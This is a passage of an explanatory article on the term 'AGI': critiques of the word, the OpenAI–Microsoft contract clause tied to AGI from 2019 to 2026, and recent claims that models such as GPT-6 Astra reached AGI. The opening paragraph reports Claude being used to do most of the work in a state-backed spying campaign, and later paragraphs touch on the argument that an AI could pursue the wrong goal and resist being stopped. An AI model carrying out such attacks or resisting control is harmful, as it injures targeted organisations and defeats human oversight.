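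Cyber attacks do not require generality or autonomy either, since a program that only finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. But autonomy makes larger attacks possible. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The model did not need a goal of its own, because people chose the targets and stepped in at a few important decisions.

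### The case against the word

Some critics argue that the term "AGI" does harm whether or not the arguments about danger are sound. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* says the term worsens six "traps". One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word don't notice that they want different things. Another is "generality debt", the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A third is exclusion, since the doctors and lawyers whose work AGI is supposed to do have little say in designing it. The paper recommends replacing the single goal of AGI with many specific goals.

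The paper also considers defining AGI better, but argues that even a careful definition cannot remove the word's cultural associations, which let interested parties imagine a utopia or a catastrophe in support of "their calls for more power and resources". It concedes that some researchers may avoid the traps while keeping AGI as a goal. The traps are real, but most of them predate the current excitement about AGI. The paper gives examples of each, but no comparison to show how much worse the word made them.

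The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize the goal of building AGI as well as the term. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI through a group of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, back to twentieth-century eugenics. That history may explain what some of AGI's supporters hope for, but it cannot show whether any premise of the takeover argument is false. Their stronger objection is that such a general system can't be properly tested. Engineers test a product under its standard operating conditions, such as loads up to a bridge's stated maximum, but nobody can list those conditions for a system that is supposed to work in any environment. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a well-defined purpose. Their position is closer to that of people who fear an AI takeover than either side usually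 admits, because those people also object to building very general systems that nobody can test.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes ordinary hype, which promises something soon and collapses if it fails to arrive, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. Nobody can check the second kind of promise in the present, so investment can continue for years. Vagueness also helps because each investor can imagine the version of AGI they would like to own. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that deep hype serves a cyberlibertarian and longtermist programme that treats regulation as obsolete and private companies as the proper guardians of humanity's future.

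The paper draws on statements and documents by leading figures in AGI. These can show what those figures promised, but not whether the promises persuaded investors who wouldn't otherwise have invested. The paper's political argument also fits some people better than others. Many of those who talk most about superintelligence want governments to ban it, which would be odd if they thought regulation was obsolete.

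One reply to all three critiques is that the arguments about danger can be made without the word. Bostrom's theses are about planning, and Russell's example is about a program whose result is known in advance. In its 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, the Center for AI Safety asks governments to treat the risk like pandemics and nuclear war, and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Someone who dislikes both terms can still ask whether companies are likely to build a system that pursues the wrong goal and can defeat attempts to stop it.

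The reply answers the claim that the danger is an artefact of vague language, but not the complaint that talk of AGI attracts money to a few companies and draws attention away from people harmed by existing systems. A warning about a nearly all-powerful machine can also advertise the company building it, whatever the machine is called.

### Whether the terms changed the debate

The order of events suggests that concern about AI risk mostly came before the terms used to discuss it. Good coined the term "ultraintelligent machine" 14 years after Turing predicted that machines would take control, and Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" when his organisation was already planning to spend money on AI risk.

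Bostrom's 2014 book made "superintelligence" a familiar term outside philosophy, but the term's effect on the debate is harder to assess. The entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book that August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, considered the book a serious contribution that left unclear who should act. But AI was improving quickly at the time, which would have alarmed some people anyway, and the book's influence may have come from its long argument rather than from the term.

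There is better evidence that terms changed the questions people asked. In 2020 the Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra produced a long forecast of when developers could afford to train a transformative model. Because she used Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, she did not have to predict when a machine would be humanlike. Wording can also change the answers. One survey randomly assigned AI researchers to predict when machines could do either every task or every occupation, and the two groups' typical dates differed by decades.

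## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. In return, OpenAI let Microsoft use and sell its technology, subject to a limit that depended on AGI. The companies changed the terms several times and appear to have dropped the AGI condition in April 2026.

For most of that time, outsiders knew the clause only through summaries OpenAI published and other terms journalists reported from unnamed sources and investor documents. More details became public in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft.

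### 2019: a licence for "pre-AGI" technology

OpenAI announced on 22 July 2019 that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects this and later public wordings. In the same announcement, OpenAI described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert.

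The contract used a different definition, which the public did not see for almost seven years. The 36-page document became an exhibit in Musk's trial, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item from The Verge, quotes the contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition in OpenAI's Charter is the same except that it uses the plural "systems". The difference could matter if OpenAI built one program that outperformed lawyers, another that outperformed accountants, and so on. Together the programs might meet the Charter's definition, but none of them would meet the contract's.

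OpenAI's board would decide whether the company's technology had reached AGI. According to The Information, Microsoft's only risk was that the board might decide it had, which would let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

OpenAI had asked for the AGI condition, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI began as a non-profit and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. Investors' earnings were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. The AGI condition applied the same idea to technology by letting investors profit from the early systems while the non-profit kept control of the one that might transform the economy. In a 2023 column that Willison quotes, the finance writer Matt Levine imagined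 the board paying investors their capped return, saying "bye", and going back to running OpenAI for humanity's benefit.

As in the invented licence described earlier, the company that decided whether AGI had been reached, here OpenAI, would gain from deciding that it had. This mattered little as long as both OpenAI and Microsoft thought AGI was decades away.

### 2023: a profit test of about $100 billion

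Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The companies also signed a new agreement that year, which they did not publish. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under this agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors were entitled to. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, those profits were about $100 billion.

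Later reports described the definition differently. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* summarises it as systems "generating" $100 billion, but gives the contract's definition as AI that surpasses humans at most economically valuable work. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* combines the two, requiring a system to outperform humans and earn the money. WIRED reported in June 2025 that the contract contained two separate tests. OpenAI's board could declare AGI by itself under the Charter's definition. The profit test, added in 2023, was for "sufficient AGI", and Microsoft had to approve any claim that OpenAI had achieved it.

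WIRED's account fits the other evidence best. It explains why some reporters heard about a profit figure and others about human performance, and why the companies' public statements kept using the Charter's wording. But nobody has published the 2023 agreement, so readers cannot check WIRED's description of it.

"Generating" $100 billion is also a different condition from having the "ability to generate" it. OpenAI could meet the first only by earning the money, which would take years. At the end of 2024 it was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. OpenAI might have met the second condition with a convincing forecast. Microsoft would then have had to decide whether it believed the forecast, and would have lost some of its rights if it did.

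The threshold may also have been rising. At Musk's trial, his lawyers produced a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to the company's board. GeekWire reported that the memo projected a $92 billion return on Microsoft's $13 billion investment, with a footnote adding 20% a year from 2025. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) adds that OpenAI would have needed $275 billion to pay all its investors their target returns. The reported $100 billion is therefore close to Microsoft's share and far below the total.

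The public evidence does not show whether the profit test used Microsoft's target and rose with it. If it did, and the target rose as the memo described, four annual increases would have taken the threshold from $92 billion to about $191 billion. A system able to earn $100 billion would have passed at the start and failed four years later, even if neither the system nor the wording of the contract had changed.

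As a measure of general intelligence, the profit test had the same flaw as the economic tests described earlier, because a narrow product could pass it. A generally intelligent system could also fail it. If several companies built systems that outperformed people at most jobs, competition might push prices so low that none of them made much profit. But the test makes sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it what it was owed, regardless of what anyone thought about the system's intelligence.

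Accounts also conflict over what Microsoft would lose. OpenAI stated on its website in 2023 that Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology. Futurism, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reported in 2025 that the partnership would end when OpenAI achieved AGI and that Microsoft would lose access to later products. According to Luciano-Adams, however, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the court that the 2023 agreement had expanded Microsoft's access to include AGI. Molo was trying to show that OpenAI had given too much to Microsoft, so he had a reason to describe the licence broadly. The conflict could arise because the two tests had different consequences. For example, Microsoft might have had access to a system that met the Charter's definition until OpenAI also met the profit test.

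### Musk's request that a court decide

In February 2024, while the companies were still keeping their terms private, Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court and asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was an AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint cited GPT-4's exam results, including a top-tenth score on the bar exam, and a paper by Microsoft's own researchers, who had called GPT-4 an early but incomplete version of an AGI. Musk also argued that OpenAI's new board could not judge the question independently of Microsoft.

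OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that GPT-4 was not an AGI, because people still did vastly more of the economy's work than it did. Musk had cited the model's exam results, while Kwon cited how much work it had done in the labour market. The Charter's wording does not make clear whether ability or work actually done is what counts. But the exam results were weak evidence even of ability, since the bar exam tests only a small part of what a lawyer does, and GPT-4 could not work for long without supervision.

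The court never ruled on the question. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court that August. When OpenAI (2025) answered the federal claims, it described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", leaving out autonomy, economic value and the word "most". The phrase would cover a chess program if read literally, but OpenAI was summarising its mission, not proposing a test.

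Musk's federal case went to trial in 2026 and mainly concerned whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its non-profit mission. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* describes the central accusation as "stealing" a charity. OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft all denied it. According to a machine-written summary from Studio Global, a federal judge later dismissed the case.

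Musk was not a party to the licence, and he owned a competing AI company, so he had his own reasons to want Microsoft to lose access. But his request exposed a gap in the 2019 arrangement. The condition was supposed to protect the public from private control of AGI, yet only OpenAI's board could apply it. If the board failed to declare AGI when it should have, members of the public had no obvious way to challenge that failure.

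### Who gained from an early or a late verdict

By 2025, OpenAI had strong reasons to want the power to declare AGI. A declaration could have let it keep its newest technology from Microsoft and sell that technology through other companies. Even without declaring AGI, it could use the possibility to bargain for better terms. Microsoft gained from every year without a declaration, because it kept its access, its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would use one high-performing model as an excuse to declare AGI too early (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*).

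The two chief executives' opinions about AGI matched their companies' interests. According to The Wall Street Journal's sources, as reported by Futurism, Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella doubted that anyone could achieve it. Both may have been sincere. Altman had been optimistic about AGI long before the clause was worth much money, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start a company to build it. But given those interests, neither company could treat the other's opinion as neutral evidence.

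Declaring AGI would also have been risky for OpenAI, because it depended on Microsoft for much of its computing power and Microsoft would almost certainly have contested the declaration in court. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise its for-profit arm. SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on the reorganisation, and Tom's Hardware put the money at stake at $30 billion. The Decoder reported that Microsoft withheld its consent because it wanted OpenAI to give up the AGI clause.

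The clause therefore affected the negotiations even though OpenAI never invoked it. OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI, while Microsoft could respond by blocking the reorganisation. Microsoft probably had the stronger position, because OpenAI needed the money soon and whether it had achieved AGI was still a matter of opinion.

### October 2025: an expert panel

The companies reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft accepted the reorganisation and received about 27% of the new for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft could now try to build AGI alone or with other partners.

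OpenAI also separated Microsoft's rights, so that AGI no longer affected all of them in the same way. These are the published terms, next to those that replaced them in April 2026:

| Right or duty | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's licence | Until AGI | None |
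| Sale of access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI, with some exceptions | Through any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's licence to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
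| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

The first row shows the largest change from 2019. The original licence covered only pre-AGI technology, but Microsoft would now keep its rights to models built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that OpenAI did not describe. After October 2025, a verified declaration of AGI would still have changed who got paid and who else could sell the technology, but it would no longer have denied Microsoft rights to AGI. The clause had lost most of its original purpose six months before the companies stopped tying payments to it.

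The research licence covered OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, and models meant only for research or internal use. It did not cover the weights of released models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Microsoft kept its rights to those weights through 2032, so AGI could at most have ended its access to OpenAI's research on new models.

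The dates in the table also depend on two different events. The payments and the research licence would have ended when the panel *verified* AGI, but the limits on Microsoft's computing power would have ended when OpenAI *declared* it. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted "until AGI", which could mean either date, or the date when OpenAI first built the system. Unless the full agreement is clearer than the summary, the companies could have agreed that OpenAI had built an AGI and still disagreed about when those rights ended.

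Nolan rightly calls the panel a win for Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by itself. Even if OpenAI was correct that it had reached AGI, its payments to Microsoft would continue while the experts deliberated. But the panel had no published power to declare AGI on its own, so it protected Microsoft from a premature declaration without preventing a late one. OpenAI usually had a financial reason to declare AGI as soon as it could, so this gap mattered less to the two companies than to outsiders such as Musk.

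Independent experts would still have had to interpret the definition. On the day of the announcement, Altman called the term AGI "hugely overloaded", according to the Verge article *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. If the panel used the Charter's definition, it would have had to settle points left open there, such as the meaning of "most". Labour economists might have interpreted the word differently from computer scientists, so the choice of experts could have decided the verdict. OpenAI's announcement did not say who would choose them, a question raised in the Verge article. The announcement also did not specify how many experts there would be, what evidence they could demand, how quickly they had to decide, or whether either company could appeal.

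On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it "remains the same". The statement did not include the definition. It was doubtful that the profit test reported in 2024 was still in force, because the reorganisation had, according to GeekWire, removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. If the test still referred to the maximum profits that early investors could receive, that maximum no longer existed. The companies might have kept the old figure as a fixed number, or they might have dropped the profit test in October and meant only that nothing had changed since then.

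### What a year's delay was worth

The revenue share is the easiest part of the clause to price. Slashdot's summary of The Information's reporting puts the share at 20% and OpenAI's projected 2024 revenue at $4 billion. Suppose OpenAI earns that much in a year under the October 2025 terms and believes it has built an AGI. It would owe Microsoft $800 million for that year if the panel waited until the end of the year to verify the AGI, and nothing if the panel verified it at the start.

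Each month of deliberation would therefore cost OpenAI about $67 million, which Microsoft would gain. At $40 billion in annual revenue, a year of deliberation would cost OpenAI $8 billion, or about $670 million a month. For comparison, Quartz reported during the trial that Microsoft had collected roughly $9.5 billion in total revenue through its relationship with OpenAI.

OpenAI's revenue was likely to grow as its systems improved, so a dispute over AGI would have involved more money as the systems came closer to meeting any definition. Vague contract terms matter less when little money is at stake, but here the most money would have been at stake when it was hardest to tell whether a system qualified.

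The calculation leaves out several factors. The October terms allowed OpenAI to spread its payments over a longer period, which would have lowered their present value. Microsoft was also paying OpenAI a share of some of its own revenue, and it is unclear from the published terms whether AGI would have ended those payments too. More importantly, a verdict that AGI had been reached would have affected exclusivity, which might have been worth more to both companies than the revenue share but has no published price.

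### April 2026: payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress"

The companies amended their agreement again six months after creating the panel. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until the end of 2030, up to a total cap. These payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

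The announcement did not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* also reports that OpenAI must pay 20% whatever anyone declares about AGI. The published terms support this conclusion for the payments, which now end on a fixed date, and for exclusivity, which ended immediately. The AGI condition may still apply to the research licence, which under the October terms was to end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, because OpenAI did not mention that licence in April.

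Under the October terms, the revenue share had no end date other than the panel's verification of AGI. In giving up those terms, each company lost the chance of a very good outcome. OpenAI could have stopped paying early if the panel had verified AGI soon, and Microsoft might have collected payments for decades if the panel never did.

The value of the exchange depends on the cap, which OpenAI did not publish. GeekWire, citing The Information, reported that it was $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in revenue at the 20% rate. Counting from the start of the new terms, OpenAI pays more than it would have under the old ones if the panel would have verified AGI before the end of 2030 and before OpenAI had earned $190 billion. Otherwise, it pays less. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates that OpenAI will reach the cap around 2028. If so, the amendment was a good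 deal for OpenAI unless it expected the panel to verify AGI within about two years.

The amendment is weak evidence of what either company believed about the technology. OpenAI may not have expected AGI by 2028, or it may have expected to build AGI by then but doubted that the panel would agree. It may also have accepted a worse deal on payments to end Microsoft's exclusivity.

### Why the companies dropped the condition

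In its announcement, OpenAI gave simplicity, flexibility and predictability as its reasons for the new terms. It also wrote that "the rapid pace of innovation" required the partnership to evolve. Companies write such sentences about almost any change to a contract, so this one is weak evidence that AGI was near.

Some of the commercial pressures are better documented. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers. Marketing Edge reported that its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, had told staff earlier in April that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's ability to "meet enterprises where they are". OpenAI had also signed a large cloud computing agreement with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors, according to The New York Times (2026). These facts explain why OpenAI wanted to end Microsoft's exclusivity, but it could have ended exclusivity and left the revenue share tied to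 AGI.

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public is a better explanation for the new payment terms. Prospective investors want to know how much of the company's revenue will go to Microsoft, and for how long. Under the October terms, OpenAI would pay 20% until a panel agreed that it had built AGI, which is hard to define. The new terms set a cap and an end date, which are much easier to put in a financial forecast. PitchBook argued that without the cap, OpenAI could not break even in time to meet its infrastructure obligations.

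Microsoft had already tried to remove the AGI condition in 2025, and the panel was a compromise, according to The Decoder's account of The Information's reporting. Microsoft's opposition is the most direct evidence about the condition itself. By April 2026 OpenAI wanted an end to exclusivity, which only Microsoft could grant. The companies may simply have traded one change for the other, but no published document shows this.

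The difficulty of defining AGI probably made the clause less attractive to both companies, since each could lose billions on an unpredictable verdict. But the evidence does not show that they dropped the condition because they had failed to agree on a definition. OpenAI never declared AGI, and there is no public sign that the panel ever met. Even a clear definition would have left OpenAI's payments dependent on a future invention, which investors might have disliked just as much.

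Several parts of the arrangement are still undisclosed:

- the full text of the 2023 and October 2025 agreements, including the exact profit test
- the membership and rules of the expert panel, if the companies ever appointed one
- the official amount of the payment cap, and whether earlier payments count towards it
- Microsoft's current rights to OpenAI's research methods
- the financial terms after 2030, which PitchBook also lists as unknown.

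A stock listing could reveal some of this. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in 2026 that OpenAI had confidentially submitted its listing papers to the regulator. Companies that list in the United States normally must publish their most important contracts, although they can black out some commercially sensitive terms.

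## Claims that AGI has arrived, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI never declared AGI under its contract with Microsoft, but people had been claiming since 2023 that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president made that claim too in September 2026, about four months after the two companies stopped tying payments to AGI. These people used different standards, and some gave none.

### From GPT-4 to early 2026

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Musk later cited in his lawsuit. They had early access to GPT-4 and tried it on unusual problems, such as drawing a unicorn in a language meant for technical diagrams. They used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists signed in 1994, which includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. They defined AGI as a system with these abilities at or above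 the human level. They called GPT-4 an incomplete version partly because it arguably couldn't learn from experience. It could use what someone told it during a conversation, but it kept nothing afterwards.

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced that AGI was already here, without calling it "incomplete". Musser explains that they based this on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. A chess engine and a language model both train on a single task, but Agüera y Arcas thinks predicting the next word is special because doing it well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a system a far wider range of abilities. Human abilities don't all depend on language, since people who lose it after an injury can sometimes still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies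 that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. The standard he and Norvig used requires breadth but no particular level of reliability.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored so well on Chollet's ARC puzzles that some people asked whether the company had built AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that Chollet said it had not, because o3 still failed a "fair number" of simple tasks. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Altman called it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but did not call it AGI. According to The Star's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025), he felt that an AGI should keep learning after its release, which GPT-5 did not do. Bubeck and colleagues had found the same limitation in GPT-4.

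In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego answered yes. They argued that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability, judged against individual people. In their view, it doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has, or a humanlike way of thinking. This standard is much easier to meet than the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, which compares a system with skilled people at each task. A model with no lasting memory can also meet it, because people with severe amnesia are still intelligent.

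A month later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used a commercial standard when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "we've achieved AGI". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) gives his definition as the ability to create a $1 billion company. According to TechSpot, his evidence was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, which does not show that an AI system has built such a company. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts his claim with recent research papers that disagreed.

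### What Brockman and Huang said in September 2026

Altman dismissed the term "AGI" just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In a podcast interview released on 1 September (Sources, *Trailer*), he called it "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Yet he also told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to invent new things that mattered, which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

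Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at the press briefing for Astra on 3 September. The reports quote different parts of what he said:

- He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".
- He predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding: "I think it might be about this model."
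- He gave his own opinion, which NDTV quotes as "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified.
- A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in the account that Siegler quotes.
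- He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Brockman therefore gave a personal opinion and avoided the question about the company's position. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and lists its test results, but does not use the term AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that the company's official account did not use the term either.

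He was even vaguer in an interview he recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. When the interviewer asked whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously, Brockman said that as long as a system can learn from its user and adapt, whether it stores memories in its weights or in a scratchpad is a detail.

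On 6 September Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI and said another 400,000 Nvidia chips were on the way. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips for Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company that February. Huang didn't repeat his $1 billion test, and nobody had shown that Astra met it. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the idea would remain "a hypothetical" until someone built such a business with an AI model, or an agent built one alone.

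### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the research community's conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. The Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by observing that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Society therefore looked elsewhere for standards and found no generally accepted test.

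These are some of the results it collected. OpenAI reported most of the scores itself, while ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 independently.

| Test | What it involves | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Conversation that passes for a person's | None; evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | Creating something the system's designers can't explain by its design | None; evidence from earlier GPT models only |
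| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Work by AI agents | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating work tasks | 41.4% |

These results are hard to sort into passes and failures because most of the tests have no score at which a system counts as AGI. Even a low score does not show that people would do better. TechSpot noted that several of Anthropic's Claude models beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, so Astra did not lead on every measure, but that does not show how Astra compares with people.

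Other tests on the Society's list, such as Wozniak's coffee test, need a body. The list also includes research on household robots and self-driving cars. Astra can attempt these only if someone connects it to a machine. That gap matters only if the definition includes physical tasks.

The Society also distinguished Astra's achievements from OpenAI's. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra converted it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is strong evidence about what AI can do, but only the conversion counts towards the claim that *Astra* is an AGI.

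One test on the list has a definite pass mark. In December 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed on ten tasks as the terms of a bet about AI at the end of 2027. The tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything.
2. Answer questions about the plot and characters of a new novel.
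3. Write engaging short biographies without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
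9. Make a scientific discovery good enough for a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check.

Success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. The September results are most relevant to the fourth and tenth tasks. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is an impressive example of the tenth, though that task covers arbitrary proofs rather than one chosen by OpenAI. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the fourth, but its games are much smaller than most commercial video games.

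### Why Astra got both 62.7% and 99.9%

In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only its own notes from one turn to the next. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long. If a model works out what a switch does but does not note it, it may have to work it out again in the standard set-up but not with the adapter.

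ARC Prize ran both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard one, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the highest. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even "none". This suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games, and that most of its failures in the standard set-up came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

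OpenAI had objected to the standard set-up before Astra came out, so it didn't invent the adapter argument to defend Astra's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, covers the same two features and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument is also reasonable, because people playing a game can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up too.

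News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the standard set-up. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that it made this mistake too, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

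With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. It had expected people to remain more efficient than machines by this measure. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so this result may be the best evidence in Astra's favour. But the count covers only actions within a game and leaves out everything Astra learned in training, which Chollet's definition would include.

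ARC Prize denies that a perfect score would prove AGI. It designs its tests to find things that people can do and AI can't, so a success shows only that one such gap has closed. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect. Much of what people do has none of these features. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote after seeing Astra's results that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

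### What researchers thought was missing

Goertzel, who had helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is a serious criticism by his own standards but closer to praise by the Charter's, because a machine that could do whatever a skilled researcher does, but faster, would outperform that researcher at paid work. His remark is also one person's impression after a short time with the model, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the company's models were solving famous problems in mathematics.

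Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to how current systems learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. Test scores cannot resolve this objection, because it concerns how Astra acquired its abilities. Bach's standard is also well above human level, so a machine could equal people in every respect and still not meet it.

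Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would refute the claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability, but not the view of Chen and colleagues, who don't require a general intelligence to be good at everything. Walsh doubts that there will be a single test for AGI, because the G stands for "general".

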